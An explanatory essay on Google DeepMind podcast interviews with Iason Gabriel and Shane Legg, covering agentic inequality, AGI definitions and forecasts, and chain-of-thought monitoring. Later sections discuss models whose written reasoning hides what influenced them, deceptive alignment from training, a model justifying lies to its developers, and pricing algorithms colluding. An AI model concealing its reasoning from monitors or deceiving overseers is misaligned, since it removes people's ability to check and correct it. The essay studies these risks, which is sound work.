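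It improves on "helpful, honest and harmless", an influential set of aims for chatbots that researchers at Anthropic proposed in 2021. Those aims don't make clear what a chatbot should do when helping one person harms another, as when two people want the same appointment.

The paper's treatment of deception also differs from Dragan's. She feared a model that hides a bad goal, while the examples in the paper's chapter on alignment include chatbots that pretend to have feelings. The Anthropic researchers valued honesty because it makes a chatbot more useful and prevents harm. By that reasoning, a companion chatbot could tell a lonely man that it had missed him if the lie did him good. Gabriel and his co-authors suggest that honesty may also matter in its own right, which would count against the lie even if the man felt better and never learned the truth.

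### Unequal agents

The podcast had a segment on "agentic inequality" almost a year before Gabriel and three colleagues published a paper on it, *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin et al., 2025). They use the term for differences in power and outcomes that come from unequal access to agents. A person may have no agent they can afford or use, a worse agent than their neighbour's, or one agent when a company has thousands.

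The authors give two reasons why agents differ from the better tools that rich people have always had. Somebody with many agents is closer to an employer with a large staff than to a person with a good computer. Agents also deal directly with each other, so a weak one can lose its user money in a negotiation. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), another paper Gabriel co-wrote, cites preliminary studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. It adds that agents can bargain far more often than people can, so small advantages could add up.

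The effect could also go the other way. Sharp and colleagues point out that a cheap agent could fill in forms and claim benefits for people who now miss out because they can't manage the paperwork. Well-off people already pay accountants and lawyers for such help, so a basic agent might do more for those who have never had any. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts the early evidence that weaker agents lose out, but suggests that agents could also reduce the power online platforms have over their users. It mentions two proposed remedies, a guaranteed basic service and credentials for matching agents of similar ability, and presents both as difficult to achieve.

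An agent's effect on other people depends largely on whether it is helping its user with paperwork or competing for something scarce. Nobody loses if a form becomes easier for everybody, but giving everybody an agent that is better at winning a hospital's last appointment doesn't create more appointments.

### Fry's market objection

Fry put the competitive problem to Gabriel by comparing assistants with driverless cars. She said people want the car that will save their own life, and "you want to buy the assistant that will give you the advantage". We might all prefer roads where cars protect pedestrians and passengers equally, but each of us might still buy the car that puts its passengers first.

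The appointment shows how strong this objection is. Suppose ten patients want it, each has one agent, and the hospital picks a request at random, so everyone has a 10% chance. If one patient pays for 11 agents, 11 of the 20 requests are theirs, which raises their chance to 55% and lowers everybody else's to 5%. The others then have good reason to do the same. Once all ten have 11 agents, each is back at 10%, but they have paid for 110 agents and the hospital has 110 requests to process. A patient who went back to a single agent would have a 1% chance. All of this can happen without any patient being malicious or any agent disobeying its user.

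Gabriel accepted the point but replied that assistants need not meet in "a chaotic market system" and could instead work for their users' advantage in "a kind of collectively joined up way". He had given Hendrix the example of city traffic, where drivers with no overall view get in each other's way and a coordinated system could get them all home sooner. The shortened transcript ends with Gabriel's reply, but the recording continues for about seven more minutes, in which they return to value alignment and then discuss the future before Fry closes with her own reflections.

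Traffic suits his argument because coordination can make every driver's journey shorter. Agreeing to a limit of one request each would also help the ten patients, by saving them the cost of the extra agents. But any patient who broke the agreement would raise their own chance from 10% to 55%, so somebody has to enforce it.

Tomašev and colleagues describe a possible arrangement for when two assistants want the same holiday accommodation for the same dates. One pays the other to give way, using a currency made for agents, and the assistant that gives way spends the payment on something its user cares about more. To make this fair, the researchers consider giving every user's agent the same starting budget, an idea they take from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The scheme is attractive, but a better negotiator would still get more from the same budget. If people could buy the currency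 with ordinary money, the budgets would not stay equal for long, and the researchers say that regulators would have to control the exchange.

Sharp and colleagues do not name an obvious candidate to run such a system. A single company could coordinate the assistants it makes, but it would then have a lot of power over its users and a reason to stop them leaving. The companies could agree on rules together, though assistants that bargain as a group might start to resemble a cartel. Their paper cites research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without anyone telling them to collude.

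The most likely enforcer seems to be whoever controls the thing people want. A hospital can accept only one request per patient and refuse any assistant that breaks the rule. Companies would then have a commercial reason to join, because an assistant that cannot book appointments is hard to sell. This would probably work for public services, but it is much less promising for landlords or ticket sellers, who may welcome 110 agents bidding against each other. Fry's objection still applies in those markets unless governments make their own rules.

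Since the interview, agents have spread faster than any system for coordinating them. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Sharp and colleagues wrote that agents were beginning to do economically valuable work, and that more capable models typically cost more to use. Moon FM lists a June 2026 Fry episode called "When millions of AI agents meet", with segments on delegation between agents and on building an economy for them. That same month, Google DeepMind and its partners offered researchers up to $10 million to study how large groups of agents behave. "No single lab can solve multi-agent safety alone", the company wrote in its announcement, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026). The money is for test environments, ways to monitor agents, and checks on the systems agents use to prove their identity and make commitments, which would be useful to a coordinator but do not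 create one.

Some at Google now think the problem is even more important. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that AGI may arrive as a society of agents with abilities that no single model has. If so, rules for how agents treat each other would be a large part of making AGI safe. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika also co-wrote the assistants paper.

Vallor was less hopeful than Gabriel that companies would produce the outcomes people want by themselves. She told Hendrix that commercial incentives in AI are misaligned with those outcomes, and that regulation or public resistance might have to force a change. She also objected to saying that "we" must choose what to build, a habit she admitted sharing, because a few governments and very large companies make most of the choices. Gabriel wanted a wider public conversation about assistants. Vallor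 replied that people also need the power to decide, and warned against giving them "a voice, but not a say".

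## Shane Legg on ethical reasoning in machines, December 2025

Gabriel wanted the public to help decide how an AI should weigh one person's interests against another's. A year later, Fry asked Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, how a machine could weigh those interests. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (11 December 2025), he proposed that a model should reason through a hard moral case in writing before it acts, so that people can check the reasoning. The idea interests him because he expects AI to far surpass human intelligence, and global competition may make that impossible to stop.

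### Minimal AGI, full AGI and superintelligence

Legg distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. The lowest, minimal AGI, matches typical human thinking. Full AGI can do everything human minds can, including inventing new theories in physics and writing great symphonies. Artificial superintelligence is far beyond that, although Legg admitted that every exact definition he had tried had a significant problem.

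Legg suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to a former colleague, Ben Goertzel, who was planning a book about machines that can do many different things. In the notes for Legg's 2022 episode with Fry, in its episode list, Google DeepMind credits Legg with coining the phrase. In 2025 he told Fry that the phrase had already appeared in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and security.

Legg's test for minimal AGI has two stages. An AI first attempts perhaps thousands of tasks on which researchers know how well people typically do, and a single failure rules it out. If it passes, a team with full access to its inner workings spends a month or two looking for an ordinary mental task it can't do. The second stage is more valuable because developers can't easily train a model for whatever a hostile team thinks up, as they can for a published test.

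The test is stricter than the definition, though. If there are 2,000 tasks and a typical person has a 99% chance of managing each one, that person will fail about 20 and so will not qualify as a minimal AGI. Legg told Fry that he did not want a standard that many people would fail, but requiring typical performance on every task comes close to setting such a standard.

In December 2025, Legg thought no model had reached that point yet. Models were poor at learning new skills over a long period, as a person does in a new job. They could recognise a red car and a blue car in a picture, but might not work out which was bigger if one was further away. He expected developers to fix such faults within a few years, partly with better-chosen data and new designs, such as a memory store whose contents the model gradually absorbs through further training.

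Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, as The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* also reported. He expected full AGI three to six years later, or roughly 2031 to 2034 if minimal AGI arrives in 2028. He said the 2028 forecast had been on his blog since 2009. Fry admired the consistency and told listeners that he has "had a habit of being right".

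Nobody can score a forecast about 2028 yet, and a good forecast should usually change as the years pass. Suppose that in 2009 someone gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving before 2026 and another 25% chance of arriving between 2026 and 2028. If 2026 begins without AGI, the chance of it arriving by 2028 falls from 50% to 33%, which is 25 out of the remaining 75. To stay at 50%, the forecaster would need to have seen faster progress than they expected. Legg may well think he has, in which case the faster progress has offset the years without AGI and left his forecast unchanged.

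He gave the same odds in September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report of his interview with the *Financial Times*. OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had declared that AGI had arrived. Legg thought this was premature. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts models in unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Even the higher score would cover only one kind of task in Legg's first stage.

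Legg's colleagues use the term "AGI" differently. That month he, Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays about AGI. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that its opening essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, which is close to what Legg calls full AGI. Two people at the company could therefore agree entirely about the technology but give dates for "AGI" several years apart.

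### System two safety

Legg calls his proposal "system two safety", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, instinctive thinking (system one) and slow, deliberate thinking (system two). Fry gave the example of someone who feels a rush of anger, then takes a breath and considers the consequences before reacting.

Legg's example was a lie that saves a life. Some bad people are coming for somebody, and a lie would protect that person. With a few details filled in, a model's reasoning would go like this:

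1. It sets out the situation. Two men want to kill somebody who is hiding upstairs, and they ask where he is.
2. It lists the possible actions, which are to tell the truth, refuse to answer or lie.
3. It predicts the consequences. The truth gets the man killed, a refusal may give him away, and a lie probably saves him.
4. It weighs the actions against a set of ethical norms. Lying is bad, but letting him die is worse, so it lies.

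Today's reasoning models already write out a chain of thought before they answer. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that a model can do only so much computation in one step, so on a hard problem it writes down an intermediate result and uses it as input for the next step. A person or another program can also read these notes.

Legg had presented the plan to safety researchers two years earlier, in the talk *System Two Safety* (2023). He argued that any safe AGI needs a good model of the world, reliable reasoning and a clear specification of the values it should follow. He called building such a system "the obvious thing" and invited the audience to tell him why it was a terrible idea. He thought the specification would not be too hard if people want fairly normal human values, because a model that understands people already represents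 those values and developers only have to point to them.

In the same talk, Legg announced that Dragan would lead a new safety team. Dragan has since argued that developers cannot do this pointing reliably.

The lie is also an awkward example. Legg used it to show that a simple rule such as "never lie" can give the wrong answer. Immanuel Kant considered almost the same case in 1797 and, after careful reasoning, concluded that the lie would be wrong. Most people would side with Legg, but Kant reached his conclusion because he had different norms, not because he skipped a step. A model that can justify lying to a murderer could also justify lying to its developers if it decided that enough was at stake.

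### Driverless cars and the healthy patient

Fry asked whether a machine that does not live in the world as people do could be truly grounded in human ethics. Legg first pointed out that people do not share a single ethics. Gabriel's theory is an attempt to manage that disagreement. Legg thought models had already learned a lot about how norms differ between places, because their training data comes from all over the world.

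Legg answered the question about grounding by saying that people wrote much of this data, and that agents and robots will increasingly learn from acting in the world. This is a good answer about knowledge, since a robot can learn how cups behave by dropping them. But Fry had asked about what it feels like to be a person, and dropping cups doesn't teach anyone about grief. Still, a doctor can treat a pain she has never felt, so it isn't obvious that the model needs the feeling to act well.

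Fry then said that saving as many lives as possible is quite a good rule for driverless cars, but that in medicine you can't sacrifice one healthy patient to save five others. She asked Legg how he would make sure that a model reasons in the correct direction.

"You can't guarantee everything," Legg answered. He compared AI to surgery, where a surgeon can't truthfully promise that an operation is 100% safe. Developers have to make systems as reliable as they can and weigh the benefits against the risks.

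Fry asked how the model would know which rule to apply. If it applies Legg's steps to the case of the healthy patient, the first three weigh five lives against one. Better predictions help a little, because a clever model would foresee that killing the patient would make people stop going to hospitals. But most people think the killing would be wrong even if nobody found out, and the model can get that judgment only from the norms in the fourth step. If those norms were wrong, a model that reasoned perfectly would still kill the patient.

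The surgery comparison also has a problem of scale. Surgeons can estimate a risk from thousands of earlier operations, and the patient can refuse. An AI that made ten million ethical decisions a day and got 99.99% of them right would still get 1,000 wrong, possibly all in the same way. Many of the people affected would never have agreed to the risk.

Besides ethical reasoning, Legg wanted developers to test models before release, including for dangerous capabilities, then monitor them in use and withdraw them if they fail too often. He also wanted researchers to look inside the network to see what a model is trying to do, because intentions matter. People forgive someone who bumps into them by accident more easily than someone who meant to hurt them.

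### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

Legg told Fry that an AI with a strong grasp of ethics should "in principle" become more ethical than people, because it could apply its principles more consistently and reason about them at a superhuman level. In 2023 he had aimed only for the standard of a competent, highly ethical person. The stronger claim has some merit, since people make worse decisions when they are tired and are very good at justifying what suits them.

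But someone can reason well about ethics without acting on that reasoning. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that ethics professors behaved no better overall than other professors. A model might likewise produce excellent moral arguments on request while pursuing a goal that its training happened to reward. In *Shane Legg interview on alignment*, a LessWrong discussion of an earlier interview, a commenter recalled Legg saying that people must check the reasoning process because reinforcement learning can produce deceptive alignment.

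Legg himself raised a related problem with Fry, saying that people have to check that a machine's written reasoning is "an accurate reflection of what it's really trying to do".

A model's written reasoning often leaves out something that influenced its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested this by giving models a hint to the answer of a test question and checking whether their written reasoning mentioned using it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

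*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which Legg co-authored, still considers monitoring the chain of thought worth pursuing. It calls the method imperfect and possibly fragile, and asks developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise recommends such monitoring as one layer of protection among several.

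The case for monitoring a model's written reasoning is strongest when a task is too long for the model to complete without it. A model planning a complicated theft would probably have to write some of the plan down. Deciding to lie may take so little computation that the model can decide first and write the moral reasoning afterwards. So ethical choices, which Legg most wants to inspect, may be among the easier ones to hide.

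Training could make this worse. Legg wants to make the ethical reasoning "really, really tight". If developers do that by rewarding reasoning that looks good to a reader, they repeat the problem of the robot arm and its brick, and the model may learn to write admirable reasoning regardless of how it then acts.

In 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique used in Astra improves its performance but makes it reveal less of its thinking. Hashim quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who said that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper containing the request to developers.

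Dragan and her colleague Rohin Shah responded in one of the first essays from the DeepMind Institute, where Legg is managing editor. They called Astra's declining transparency worrying, according to 凤凰网, and warned that competition could weaken companies' reasons to do better. They thought regulation could help, and that developers could keep building more capable models if they designed them to stay readable. Google competes with OpenAI, so it has a commercial reason to publish this criticism, but the British government's AI Security Institute also reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

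A model could reason carefully about ethics without using words, and perhaps do it better. But Legg's plan would then no longer let other people check that reasoning.

### Brain against data centre

Fry asked whether AI would really reach superintelligence, and Legg argued from physics, comparing a human brain with a large data centre on four measures. The weights in the table replace his "few pounds" and "several million pounds".

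| Measure | Brain | Data centre | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts | 200 million watts | 10 million |
| Weight | 3 pounds | 3 million pounds | 1 million |
| Signals per second on one channel | 100 to 200 | 10 billion | 50 to 100 million |
| Signal speed | 30 metres per second | 300 million metres per second | 10 million |

Legg put the advantage at six to eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten) on every measure, and his arithmetic is right. He concluded that human intelligence is "absolutely not" the upper limit, just as no runner can beat a dragster. This seems correct, because evolution had to make a brain that fits inside a skull and runs on food, and such a brain is unlikely to be the most intelligent thing that physics allows.

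Legg's four ratios do not establish how far a machine would surpass humans. Data centres of about this power already existed when he spoke, and by his own account none contained even a minimal AGI. The missing part was knowledge of how to use the hardware, which the ratios do not measure.

The ratios also can't simply be added together. A signal travelling at 30 metres per second crosses a 15-centimetre brain in about 5 milliseconds. Light crosses a 300-metre data centre in one microsecond, so the data centre's advantage in crossing time is a factor of 5,000 rather than 10 million. The brain also makes up for its slow channels by using an enormous number of them in parallel. A data centre serving a million users at once has 200 watts for each, enough to power ten brains.

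More computing power helps surprisingly little on some problems. If every extra item in a puzzle doubles the work, a machine ten million times more powerful can handle only about 23 more items in the same time. Legg allowed for this when he told Fry that superintelligence might not be much better than people at certain things. The comparison is a good argument that machine intelligence won't stop at human level, but it doesn't show when machines will pass that level or how far beyond it they could go.

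### Jobs, wealth and March 2020

Legg now focuses mostly on what happens if AGI arrives and is reasonably safe, including whether it would be conscious and how people will make a living. He has asked leading experts about consciousness and thinks nobody knows the answer, but he is sure people will disagree about it.

Most people get their income by working. Legg said that this "may not work the same anymore" once machines can do the mental labour as well. He expects far more goods and services, so he sees the problem as how to distribute them. He offered no scheme for sharing the wealth, but said he had told the heads of leading British universities that every department should work out what AGI means for its subject. The institute he helps to run has since begun this work with an essay by Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas that evaluates eleven possible economic policies.

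Legg predicted uneven change over the next few years, with software engineering among the first fields affected. A company that used to need 100 engineers might need 20. Fry asked about the other 80, and about the graduates who were already finding it harder to get started. The figure of 20 holds only if the company wants the same amount of software as before. If each engineer becomes five times as productive and customers want five times as much software, all 100 keep their jobs. Legg did not say which level of demand he expected, though he foresaw some disruption in the labour market.

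Legg's rule of thumb is that a job is exposed to AI if someone can do all of it remotely with an ordinary laptop. Highly paid lawyers, financiers and programmers are exposed. Plumbers are relatively safe for now, because a robot would have to be able to do their work and do it more cheaply. Influencers may also be protected, since their followers want a real person. When Fry remarked that this left a lot of people exposed, Legg returned to the need for more experts to take AGI seriously.

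A year later, he seems to have been right that the debate would become more serious. Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, described calls for international collaboration on AI as reaching a "fever pitch". Progress has also been uneven, as he expected. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* describes impressive results alongside continuing trouble with complex, real-world tasks, and discusses experiments in which AI managers run a real café and shop, with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. His forecast for engineers extends several more years.

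Fry compared this to March 2020, when experts were warning about the pandemic and everyone else was still in the pub. Legg said it did feel a bit like that. He added that it is usually sensible to ignore predictions of enormous change, because most come to nothing, but that people should look at whether something fundamental is driving the change.

The comparison with March 2020 fits the public mood better than the evidence. Epidemiologists could then count cases, watch them double every few days and explain why. AI researchers have many rising scores, but nobody knows which score means that minimal AGI is close. The timing also differs, because Britain was days from a lockdown, whereas Legg told Fry in the same conversation that he did not expect the biggest disruptions within the next few years.

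Legg sounded more urgent by September 2026, when he told the *Financial Times* that capabilities were advancing "very, very" fast and must not get ahead of safety. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just proposed that companies slow their releases of the most advanced models without pausing research. Legg called the idea "worth considering" but said people still had to discuss how to carry it out.
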